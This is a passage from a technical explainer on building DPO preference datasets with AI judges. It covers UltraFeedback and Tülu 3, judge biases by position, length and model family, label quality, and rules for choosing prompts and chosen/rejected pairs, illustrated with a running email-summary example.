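2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. It included several sizes of the same model family, so that a given writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.
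3. They put the prompt and all four answers into a single request to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of every score, and gave a reason each time.

This produced about a million scores for 255,864 answers. The judge gives absolute scores but sees the competing answers, because Cui and colleagues wanted to stop its standard from drifting between requests. They also had GPT-4 look at each answer alone and give it one overall score, then trained a reward model on each kind of score, together with some human data. The model trained on the four separate scores predicted human choices 71.0% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 69.9%. Most of that gap comes from one of the four test datasets. The comparison also doesn't show whether scoring separate aspects or seeing all four answers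 helped, because both changed at once.

The result was a table of scores, which DPO cannot use directly. Pairing each answer with every other answer to the same prompt would give 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because some scores tied. The annotation software company Argilla later released a version for DPO that averages each answer's four scores and keeps one pair per prompt.

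To check the labels, Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time on average, while two students agreed with each other about 56% of the time. With three options, random guessing would give 33%, so these rates correspond to chance-corrected agreements of about 0.40 and 0.34. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for a student as another student was, although the students' agreement with each other was low. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority verdict on 68.6% of pairs.

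A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's labels also predicted the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers in the helpfulness data 66.7% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with those workers slightly less often, on a different sample.

### Tülu 3 and the email example

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) updated this method for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They replaced the older models in the pool and added answers from the model they were about to train. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

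Suppose a judge gives the four email summaries these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, two sentences | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: accurate, five sentences | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C: wrong date, two sentences | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| D: accurate, long, flattering | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.50 |

A becomes the chosen answer, and B, C and D are equally likely to become the rejected one. The average doesn't show what a model will learn from the triplet, because A's lead over B comes entirely from instruction-following, while its lead over C comes entirely from the other three aspects.

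The average also counts some mistakes more than once. Compared with A, C loses seven points for its wrong date: one for helpfulness, two for honesty and four for truthfulness. B loses three points for its extra sentences, all in one column. The wrong date therefore counts more than twice as much as the extra sentences, because the aspects overlap and not because anyone chose that weighting. The weighting may be about right for a meeting, but whether it is a flaw depends on what the user needs.

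The choice to weight the aspects equally also affects the result. D beats C by half a point, but C would beat D by 3.4 to 3.0 if instruction-following counted double. Flattery isn't scored separately and lowers D's honesty score by at most one point. A developer who worries about sycophancy would have to add a fifth aspect for it or look at the separate scores before averaging them.

### Position bias

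A model judging two answers may favour one because of its position in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three models for this by giving them 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 76.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

The order of the answers still affects newer judges, but to very different degrees. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares three of them on summaries of news articles. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 908 pairs, GPT-4o mini's on 329 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's on 142. Haiku picked the second summary in both orders for 794 of its 908 pairs, and the first in both orders for only one. *LLMAdBench* tested eight judges on answers with advertising, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear order effect in either of two conditions.

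The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and keep only pairs on which the same answer wins twice. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the better answer comes second and 70% of the time when it comes first, and its errors in the two orders are independent. It gives the same verdict twice if it is right both times or wrong both times:

$$0.85 \times 0.70 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.595 + 0.045 = 0.64$$

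So the model picks the same response in both orders for 64% of pairs, and 0.595 / 0.64 = 93% of those labels are correct. With one random order per pair, only 77.5% would be correct. The developer pays for twice as many calls and discards 36% of the pairs, but the share of wrong labels falls from 22.5% to 7%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent between the two orders, because a subtle mistake is hard to see in either. In the worst case, all the judge's errors in its more accurate order recur in the other order. The judge would then give the same verdict in both orders on 85% of pairs, but only 82% of those verdicts would be right. Swapping removes only the errors caused by order, so the judge can still make the same mistake both times. It also removes close pairs more often than easy ones, which leaves the dataset with a larger share of easy pairs.

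Developers who don't want to lose pairs can instead average the scores from both orders, as *TaP* does. Any kind of swapping calls for caution, because in *Judging the Judges* (2026) it lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on pairs designed to fool judges. Such a loss could come from how a test treats split verdicts. If the test counts each one as an error, the accuracy of the judge in the example falls from 77.5% to 59.5%, even though the labels it keeps are better. The case for swapping is stronger for preference data, where a developer can discard a pair, than for a benchmark where every pair needs a verdict.

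Scoring one answer at a time removes the effect of answer order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that scores still shift with the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores, and with the order of the criteria. Its remedy is to run the judge with several orders, so that each option appears equally often in each position, and combine the results.

### Length bias

Some judges favour longer answers, as people tend to, but others do not. *Judging the Judges* tests this by comparing answers with padded versions that add nothing useful. Three judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where 0 is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model leaned slightly towards the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge picked the longer, better one at least 88% of the time.

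Reward models can also favour either shorter or longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, where one solution in each pair is correct. In some pairs the correct solution is short, and in others a model has rewritten it to be at least two or three times as long. The last column shows the effect of a correction that cancels the reward model's internal signal for length.

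| Reward model | Correct solution is short | Correct solution is long | Long, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older and small) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, based on Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The two newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, and correcting for length recovered much of the lost accuracy. DeBERTa did well on long solutions only because it scored longer answers higher. Without that signal, it did no better than chance, whether the correct solution was long or short. A developer who assumed that every model favored long answers, and subtracted points from them, would therefore have made the two newer models worse.

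It makes sense to test the judge first. In the email example, a developer could take A, add two sentences restating the meeting time, and check which version wins. A few hundred such pairs would show the direction and rough size of the bias. Lambert and colleagues also dealt with length during training by using a version of DPO that divides each answer's change in log-probability by its token count, which makes it harder for a long answer to dominate the loss.

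### Same-family bias

A judge may also give higher scores to answers from its own model or from related ones. *UDA* (2025) compares judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model to separate this bias from the actual quality of the answers. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models from their family.

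The bias matters most when the answers come from many models and are close in quality. If a judge gave its own family an extra 0.6 points and a related model had written D, D would overtake B by 4.1 points to 4.0. UltraFeedback was exposed to this bias because GPT-4 scored answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 along with those from other models. If one model wrote both answers, the bias affects both and should largely cancel out.

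Family bias is harder to measure than position bias, because the answers from a judge's own family may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a panel of judges from several families, none of which scores its own answers. If judges from other families rate an answer just as highly, quality is the likely explanation, but if only judges from its own family rate it highly, bias is more likely. The study also records the probability each judge assigns to the text of each answer, to test whether judges favour familiar writing. For a dataset, the simplest remedy is to use a judge from a family that wrote none of the answers, and the next simplest is to average the scores of judges from different families.

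### How good the labels are

*TaP* compares the judgements of three doctoral students with those of six language models on answers to the same 300 prompts in Chinese.

| Who is compared | Lowest agreement | Highest | Average over all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7% | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| A person and a model | 74.3% | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

On average, the students agreed with the models slightly more often than with each other. How often a student and a model agreed depended more on the student than on the model. One student agreed with the models 78% of the time and another 87%, while the models' average agreement with the students ranged from 79% to 84%.

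High agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the models may share the same mistakes. These six came from different companies, but such models learn from much of the same text. There were also only three students, all working in computer science.

A more practical test is to train on the labels. Lambert and colleagues had five judges label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then ran DPO on each set of labels. The trained models' average scores over twelve benchmarks were very similar:

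| Judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 |

That fits with the agreement figures. If two judges agree on 93% of pairs, their datasets differ in only 7% of records, which leaves little room for the trained models to differ. Gaps of a few tenths could also be due to chance. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o mainly for convenience, price and speed. All five judges were capable models from 2023 and 2024, so the result doesn't show that a much weaker judge would be good enough.

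The instructions to the judge seem to matter more. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried six sets of instructions with the same judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. With each set, the judge scored four answers per prompt from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the resulting pairs. When the judge saw two answers at once, the researchers averaged its scores over both orders.

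| What the judge did | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 34.03 |
| Scored one answer at a time, without guidelines | 43.45 |
| Scored two answers together, without guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, with an explanation first | 41.75 |
| Two answers, with guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two answers, with an explanation and a checklist written for the prompt | 40.33 |

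The plainest instructions did best, and the most elaborate did worst. He and colleagues suggest that seeing two answers at once overloads the judge and that a checklist makes it consider too little. However, a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote the checklists, so the result may reflect poor checklists more than a problem with checklists in general. He and colleagues also didn't test a judge that scores one answer at a time *with* guidelines, so their experiment provides little evidence about rubrics like those of UltraFeedback and Tülu 3. Even the worst instructions produced useful labels, since every version gained at least six points over no DPO.

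*TaP* reaches the opposite conclusion about scoring single answers. It switched to comparisons because judges in preliminary experiments often gave similar answers the same score. The two findings are compatible. He and colleagues also saw many ties and one-point differences, but they had several answers per prompt and could build their dataset from the pairs with a gap in scores, whereas *TaP* needed a label for every pair. Scoring is a good choice when each prompt has many answers, and comparing is better when there are only two.

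More surprisingly, the trained model did better when the judge always gave its single most likely score, by 1.9 points over the average of five randomly sampled scores and by 1.4 points over a probability-weighted score. He and colleagues think that the most likely score is more consistent. Ties may also be part of the explanation. Suppose the judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 7, but their weighted scores are 7.1 and 7.0. Using the most likely score produces no preference pair, while using the weighted score produces one that reflects almost no real preference.

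He and colleagues also compared the Llama judge with a trained reward model from the Skywork series. At the time, the reward model ranked first on RewardBench, a test of how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. It scored 94.3, while the Llama judge ranked 40th with 84.0. Yet DPO on the judge's labels gave results 1.4 points higher on average. The comparison covers only one judge and one reward model, and the judge was more than twice as large, but it suggests that a high rank on such a test is a poor guide to which annotator will produce the best training data.

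### Labelling what a judge cannot check

The most serious objection to model labels is that a judge cannot reliably label what it cannot check. In the email example, it can compare the date in each summary with the date in the email. If the prompt calls for a proof or an obscure fact, the judge has to rely on what it learned about the subject in training, and it may label a fluent wrong answer as the better one.

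In an early case from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave the model that Cui and colleagues had trained fewer ties and more losses on reasoning tasks than people did. They then asked an expert to work out which answers were correct, and the expert's results closely matched the people's verdicts. The sample was small, and AI judges have become much better at mathematics since 2023, but so have the models they judge. Bai and colleagues had already expected AI supervision in general to work only if the supervisor's abilities keep up with those of the model it supervises.

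Human annotators have this problem too, as the dead links in Anthropic's data showed. Developers can reduce it in several ways, and rubrics are the cheapest. Developers can use a rubric to tell the judge to check the date, but the rubric doesn't supply the correct one, so it helps more when the judge would overlook an error than when the judge doesn't know the right answer.

Reference answers supply knowledge the judge lacks. Cui and colleagues drew some of their prompts from datasets that come with correct answers, so that GPT-4 could compare an answer's confidence with its accuracy. The judge then only has to decide whether two texts agree, which is much easier than solving the problem. This works for questions with a known answer but is little help with advice or creative writing.

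For some requirements, a program can replace the judge. Lambert and colleagues produced more than 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained constraints that code can verify, such as a limit on length. The code found that the chosen answer, which GPT-4o had rated highest, satisfied its constraints in only about 26,000 pairs, or two in five. Some of the failures may not be judging errors, since all four answers to a prompt may have broken a constraint. Training on the 26,000 verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues used the unverified version in their final mixture.

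They had more success with pairs that need no judge. They took a prompt with a good answer, had GPT-4o loosen one of the prompt's constraints, and used an answer to the loosened prompt as the rejected answer to the original. If the original prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of the email, the loosened one might ask for five sentences. An accurate five-sentence summary would then be the rejected answer because it breaks the original limit. The label follows from how the pair was made, though it still depends on GPT-4o changing the prompt correctly. These pairs improved IFEval scores significantly.

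Developers can also save human annotators for the pairs on which a judge gives conflicting verdicts, which were 36% of pairs in the earlier example. If people labelled those pairs and were right 75% of the time, the full dataset would have 0.595 + 0.36 × 0.75 = 86.5% correct labels, compared with 77.5% for the judge alone in one order. The true gain would probably be smaller, because these pairs are often hard for people too. This approach also misses pairs on which the judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders. *DIAL* (2026) uses human labels to correct for this kind of error. It first removes the estimated effect of order from several judges' verdicts, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to learn how the judges' combined verdicts relate to what people prefer.

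## Choosing the prompts and picking one pair from many answers

After a judge has scored a set of answers, the developer must still decide which prompts to include in the dataset and which two answers complete each prompt's triplet. These decisions affect what the policy learns even if every score is right.

### Choosing prompts

While developing Tülu 3 in 2024, Lambert and colleagues tested whether adding new prompts to a preference dataset helps more than adding pairs for existing prompts. New prompts improved results, but extra pairs did not. Training on about 383,000 pairs formed from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts gave about the same results as training on 64,000 pairs. The six pairs for each prompt come from the same four answers, so the extra pairs probably repeat much of the same information. A developer who can afford more labels should therefore usually collect them for new prompts.

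Lambert and colleagues also got slightly better results from prompts that the model had not seen during SFT. Some developers still reuse SFT prompts for convenience. In *LLM-jp-4*, a family of open Japanese models, the DPO prompts came almost entirely from the SFT data (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026).

More recent evidence favors prompts whose answers get similar scores. In their AIR experiments, He and colleagues had five models answer each prompt and a judge score the answers from 0 to 9. They sorted the prompts by the variance of the five scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Scores of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 have a variance of 0.56, and scores of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 have a variance of 6.16. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 gave the best results on every benchmark, leading by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard. They also beat prompts that two language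 models had rated as top quality, by 2.2 points on average. He and colleagues think that low-variance prompts make the policy learn fine distinctions, while high-variance prompts mostly teach it to avoid obvious errors.

This filter also limits the score gap within a pair. If two of five whole-number scores differ by four or more points, the variance is at least 1.6, so a low-variance prompt cannot produce such a pair. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues found that wide gaps are harmful, which could explain part of the filter's benefit. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the filter still improved results by about a point on a dataset that already excluded wide gaps.

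Multi-turn conversations made less difference. They slightly improved answers to follow-up questions on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, but did not help on single-turn tests.

### From scored answers to a pair

Developers combine a handful of rules to turn scored answers into a triplet:

| Rule | What the developer does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one | Small differences that the judge may have got wrong |
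| Best against random | Pairs the highest-scoring answer with any lower-scoring one | Rejected answers that all fail in the same way |
| Minimum margin | Drops pairs whose scores are too close | Labels that come down to chance |
| Quality floor | Drops pairs whose chosen answer scores too low | Chosen answers that are merely less bad |
| No ties | Drops pairs with equal scores | Arbitrary labels |
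| Matched lengths | Drops pairs in which one answer is much longer | A policy that learns length instead of quality |

The selection rule also affects what the model learns. In the email example, the judge's average scores were 4.75 for A (accurate, two sentences), 4.00 for B (accurate, five sentences), 3.50 for D (long and flattering) and 3.00 for C (wrong date, two sentences). Pairing A with C trains the model to be accurate, while pairing A with B trains it to be brief.

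Pairing the best answer with the worst always picks A and C. If a dataset contained 3,000 prompts like this one, it would have 3,000 triplets about accuracy and none about brevity, and the policy might go on writing five sentences when users ask for two. Pairing the best answer with a random one would give about 1,000 triplets with each of B, C and D as the rejected answer. But a minimum margin of one point would remove the pairs with B, since A leads B by only 0.75. Requiring matched lengths would remove the pairs with B or D, so a rule that protects a dataset against length bias can also remove the pairs that teach a policy to respect a length limit.

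### Why best against worst stops improving

With more samples per prompt, the best answer gets better and the worst gets worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes the resulting pairs clearer and more useful, using two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model scored the answers, and DPO then trained each model on its own highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

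These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last column shows how many standard deviations below the mean the worst of *n* answers would fall on average, calculated by assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Answers per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Expected position of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.8 | |
| 2 | 31.9 | 0.6 below |
| 5 | 45.2 | 1.2 below |
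| 20 | 46.9 | 1.9 below |
| 60 | 43.0 | 2.3 below |
| 400 | 42.0 | 3.0 below |

Going from two answers to five helped a great deal, but going from 20 to 400 lowered the score by almost five points. The other three models did not improve steadily with more answers either.

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then selected seven answers: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so each prompt contributed one pair to each of 21 datasets. They trained four models on each dataset, which gave them 84 policies to compare.

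The most effective combination in most cases was a chosen answer near μ + 2σ and a rejected answer near μ − 2σ. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies below μ − 2σ, so this rejected answer is roughly the fifth worst of 200. Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 answers per prompt:

| Rejected answer | Chosen answer is the best | Chosen answer is near μ + 2σ |
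|---|---|---|
| The worst | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Near μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4 | |

Using the very worst answer as the rejected one lowered scores by 7 to 11 points compared with using an answer near μ − 2σ, which is strong evidence against it. The evidence for choosing μ − 2σ over μ − σ is much weaker. Their scores differ by 0.8 and 2.3 points, while a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Training on pairs of two very good answers gave the worst DPO results, though these were still better than the results without DPO.

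Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting for the poor results with the very worst answers. Those pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets whose loss they recorded for two of the models, yet the resulting policies were worse. They also offer a mathematical argument. For a large number of answers *n*, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is roughly

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$$

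They argue that the DPO loss flattens as this gap grows, which leaves little to learn. One step in the argument is weak because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which doesn't contain them.

A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 answers may be a rare kind of failure. Among 400 summaries of the email, the worst might break off after three words or switch to another language. The policy would rarely write such a summary again, and it would learn neither accuracy nor brevity from being trained to prefer A. The fifth worst of 200 is more likely to contain a mistake the policy makes regularly.

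For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the best of all *n* answers as the chosen one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. In a normal distribution, it would be closer to μ − σ on average, but the results above suggest that this matters little. With this rule, all four models improved as *n* grew from 5 to 200, although Llama 3 8B Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200.

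The extra answers add little for the compute they take. Xiao and colleagues scored 49.1 when they chose the best of 400 answers and rejected one near μ − 2σ, compared with 45.2 in their own run with five answers. Another group had already reported 48.2 for the same model by pairing the best of five answers with the worst, so a well-tuned run with five answers may come within a point of one with 400.

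### Margins and absolute scores

He et al. reached a similar conclusion about score gaps from a different kind of dataset. Their answers came from the policy and a pool of other models, and their judge gave whole-number scores. They compared pairs with a gap of 1, a gap of 2 or 3, and a gap of 4 or more, keeping the datasets the same size.

The moderate margins did best, beating a margin of 1 by 1.3 points on average and margins of 4 or more by 5.4 points. On Arena-Hard, they were barely better than a margin of 1 but beat the wide margins by 11.8 points. He and colleagues think that a small margin often reflects noise in the scores, while a wide one makes the task too easy.

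They then held the margins constant and varied the chosen answer's score. Pairs whose chosen answer scored at least 8 outperformed pairs whose chosen answer scored at most 6 by 9.4 points on average. So a pair scored 9 and 7 is much more useful than one scored 5 and 3, although both have a margin of 2. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the chosen answer itself matters most, but filtering pairs by the chosen answer's score works either way.

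A quality floor can skew the dataset towards tasks the policy already does well, and the benchmarks may not reveal this. If the policy handles a type of prompt badly, few of its answers will score 8, and the filter will remove most of those prompts. A developer can check for this by counting how many prompts of each type remain after filtering.

Finally, He and colleagues added their rules one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs:

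| Rule added | Average over five benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs, from a judge that compares two answers | 40.37 | |
| The judge scores one answer at a time | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Margin of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| High-scoring chosen answers | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| The policy's answers paired with other models' answers | 44.61 | +0.65 |
| Low-variance prompts | 45.68 | +1.07 |

The margin rule added only half a point here. The earlier 5.4-point difference came from a comparison with a dataset made up entirely of wide-gap pairs, whereas ordinary pairs already include many with moderate gaps. The gains also depend on the order in which the researchers added the rules, because the rules overlap. The main findings held when He and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback prompts and to a Qwen judge, so the findings are less likely to reflect the biases of one judge.

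### LLM-jp-4 as a complete recipe

Liu and colleagues combine most of these rules. LLM-jp-4 comes in a version with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active for any token. Both versions go through SFT and then DPO, without reinforcement learning, and each gets a DPO dataset made from its own answers. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from the SFT data, and add one new set of prompts about safety.
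2. Sample four answers to each prompt from the SFT model.
3. Have gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score each answer. It gives most answers a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, and answers to the new safety prompts a number from 1 to 5 for safety.
4. Take the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. If several answers tie for the highest score, pick one at random. If several tie for the lowest, keep up to two, which gives two triplets.
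5. For helpfulness, keep the prompt only if the highest score is above 6 and the margin is at least 2. For safety, the highest score must be above 3 and the margin at least 1.
6. Drop any pair in which one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

Suppose the judge gives the email summaries 9 for A, 7 for B, 6 for D and 4 for C. The pair is A over C, and it stays because the margin is 5 and the lengths are nearly equal. If the judge instead penalizes flattery more than wrong dates and gives D a 4 and C a 6, the pair becomes A over D. The length rule removes this pair because D is far more than 1.5 times as long as A, and the recipe as described does not substitute A over C. If the model had written four good summaries with scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8, the prompt would be dropped because the margin is only 1.

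Liu and colleagues ended up with 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Safety prompts account for less than 1% of the pairs for the smaller model.

The filters may keep fewer pairs as a model gets better at a task. LLM-jp-4 reasons in writing before it answers, with low, medium or high effort. The smaller model's dataset has 2,251 pairs from one set of Japanese mathematics problems at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. If Liu and colleagues tried similar numbers of problems at each level, the count probably fell because more reasoning made the answers more consistently right, which left more problems with no gap between the best and worst answers. Problems that the model always got wrong would drop out too, because no answer would score above 6. The remaining pairs come mostly from problems that the model solves some of the time.

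The recipe sets no upper limit on the margin, although He and colleagues found that wide margins do harm. But with only four answers per prompt, the worst one would be about one standard deviation below the mean in a normal distribution, and Xiao and colleagues saw no problem at that distance. Liu and colleagues also set β to 0.5, while Xiao and colleagues used 0.01 for three of their four models. The higher value may partly protect against overfitting to extreme pairs.

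Length can still influence training through the reasoning. Liu and colleagues told the judge not to penalise differences in reasoning length, and they meant the length cap to limit differences between final answers. A pair can therefore pass the cap even if one response has 200 tokens of reasoning and the other has 2,000. This difference can affect the loss because they compute it from the log-probabilities of all tokens in the response and don't divide by length. Lambert and colleagues did divide by length for Tülu 3.

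Liu and colleagues chose their judge partly on legal grounds. They ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models for making training data because the models' terms restrict what developers may do with the outputs or with models trained on them. A team that wants to release its model under a standard open licence should check a judge's terms before labelling anything.

### Rejected answers with a known flaw

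A developer who wants a triplet to teach one particular thing can write the flaw into the rejected answer. In the Tülu 3 pairs described earlier, for example, the rejected answers respond to a prompt that GPT-4o had loosened. Lambert and colleagues called this dataset Persona IF because its instruction-following prompts start from descriptions of invented people. For the email, this method would produce A over B, the pair that teaches brevity. Pairing the best answer with the worst never selected that pair.

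When Meta trained Llama 3 to answer questions about images, it created rejected answers by inserting errors into good answers from its SFT data, and used the originals as the chosen answers. A language model made subtle but meaningful changes, such as swapping an object, altering an attribute or adding a mistake to a calculation. The model didn't need to see the image, because changing a correct statement about it usually makes the statement false.

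Someone could have made the first triplet in the email example with this method, by changing "Thursday 12 March" in A to "Friday 13 March" to get C. Such pairs give DPO a very precise signal because the loss ignores the words before the edit. Both answers begin with "The budget meeting has moved to", so the log-probabilities of those words are identical and cancel, and training acts only on the date and the words after it.

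The drawback is that the editor invents the flaws, so they may not be mistakes the policy makes. If the policy almost never gets dates wrong, it already gives "Friday 13 March" a tiny probability, and lowering it further changes nothing that users would notice. Careless editing can also create wrong labels. If GPT-4o loosens "in two sentences" to "briefly", the new answer may still have two sentences, so it meets the original request but is labeled as rejected. A developer can remove these cases automatically when a program can check the constraint.

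### Choosing which pairs to label

Scoring every answer is affordable when a model does the labelling. When people do it, each label costs much more than sampling another answer, so a developer might sample many answers and pay for labels only on the most informative pairs. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether finding those pairs is worth the effort.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, make the case for careful selection. They study a single batch of labels, in which the developer must choose all pairs before anyone has labelled one. Under a set of simplifying assumptions, they prove that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is, up to constant factors, proportional to

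$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and the dagger stands for a generalised inverse. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's preferences depend on a list of features of each answer. The matrix $I$ describes how much those features vary among the policy's answers, and $\Sigma_D$ describes how much they differ within the pairs that the developer labels. A good selection of pairs therefore has large differences in the features that vary most among the policy's answers.

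Suppose the only features of a summary are length and accuracy, and that the policy's answers have a variance of 4 in length and 1 in accuracy. A share *p* of the labelled pairs differ by one unit in length, like A and B, and the rest differ by one unit in accuracy, like A and C. Leaving out constants, the trace is

$$\frac{4}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

An even split gives 8 + 2 = 10. The best choice, *p* = 2/3, gives 6 + 3 = 9, so an even split needs about 11% more labels for the same result. If every pair is like A and C, *p* is zero and the expression is infinite, because the policy cannot learn about length from labels about accuracy, however many there are.

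The true $I$ and $\Sigma_D$ depend on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate them from the SFT model instead. They use the model's internal representation of each answer's last token as features.

They tested the method on GPT-2 Large, which completed film reviews while a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences. In one experiment, they had 1,000 prompts with two answers each and could label 175 of the pairs. The baseline used the first 175 prompts. In the other, they had 175 prompts with eight answers each and labelled one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The baseline used the first two answers. In both experiments, training on the selected pairs produced more positive reviews than the baseline for the same amount of drift from the reference model. The results are averages over 30 and 80 repetitions, respectively, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

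A larger experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 160,800 existing comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Han and colleagues kept 50% or 60% of the comparisons (80,400 or 96,480), chosen either by their method or by taking the first ones in the dataset. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. Models trained on pairs selected by the method won more often at all three sampling temperatures. This supports the selection rule, but these are large labeling budgets.

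*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a different selection method. In its experiments, the policy keeps generating new answers during training, and a judge labels a limited number of pairs at each step. The active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the widest gap under the policy's own probabilities. The baseline picks pairs at random.

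The next table gives the results for training on harmlessness with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The win rate compares each trained model with its own SFT version, and the last two columns give the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks.

| Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
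| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Random selection did better than active selection on preferences but slightly worse on accuracy. With a strong Skywork reward model as judge, the win rates differed by less than five points for every model. Each cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own answers are already varied and relevant, so a random sample is enough to train the policy.

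Active selection did help when training was at risk of collapse. With an old DeBERTa reward model as judge, Gemma 2B lost 12.4 points of accuracy on average after random selection, but only 0.4 after active selection. The three runs with random selection varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points. In one collapse, Gemma 2B gave empty answers to all 16 test prompts, yet the Beaver reward model judging it still rated it above the SFT version more than 70% of the time. The large losses occurred only with the two weaker reward models, so using a better judge is a more direct remedy than choosing pairs more cleverly.

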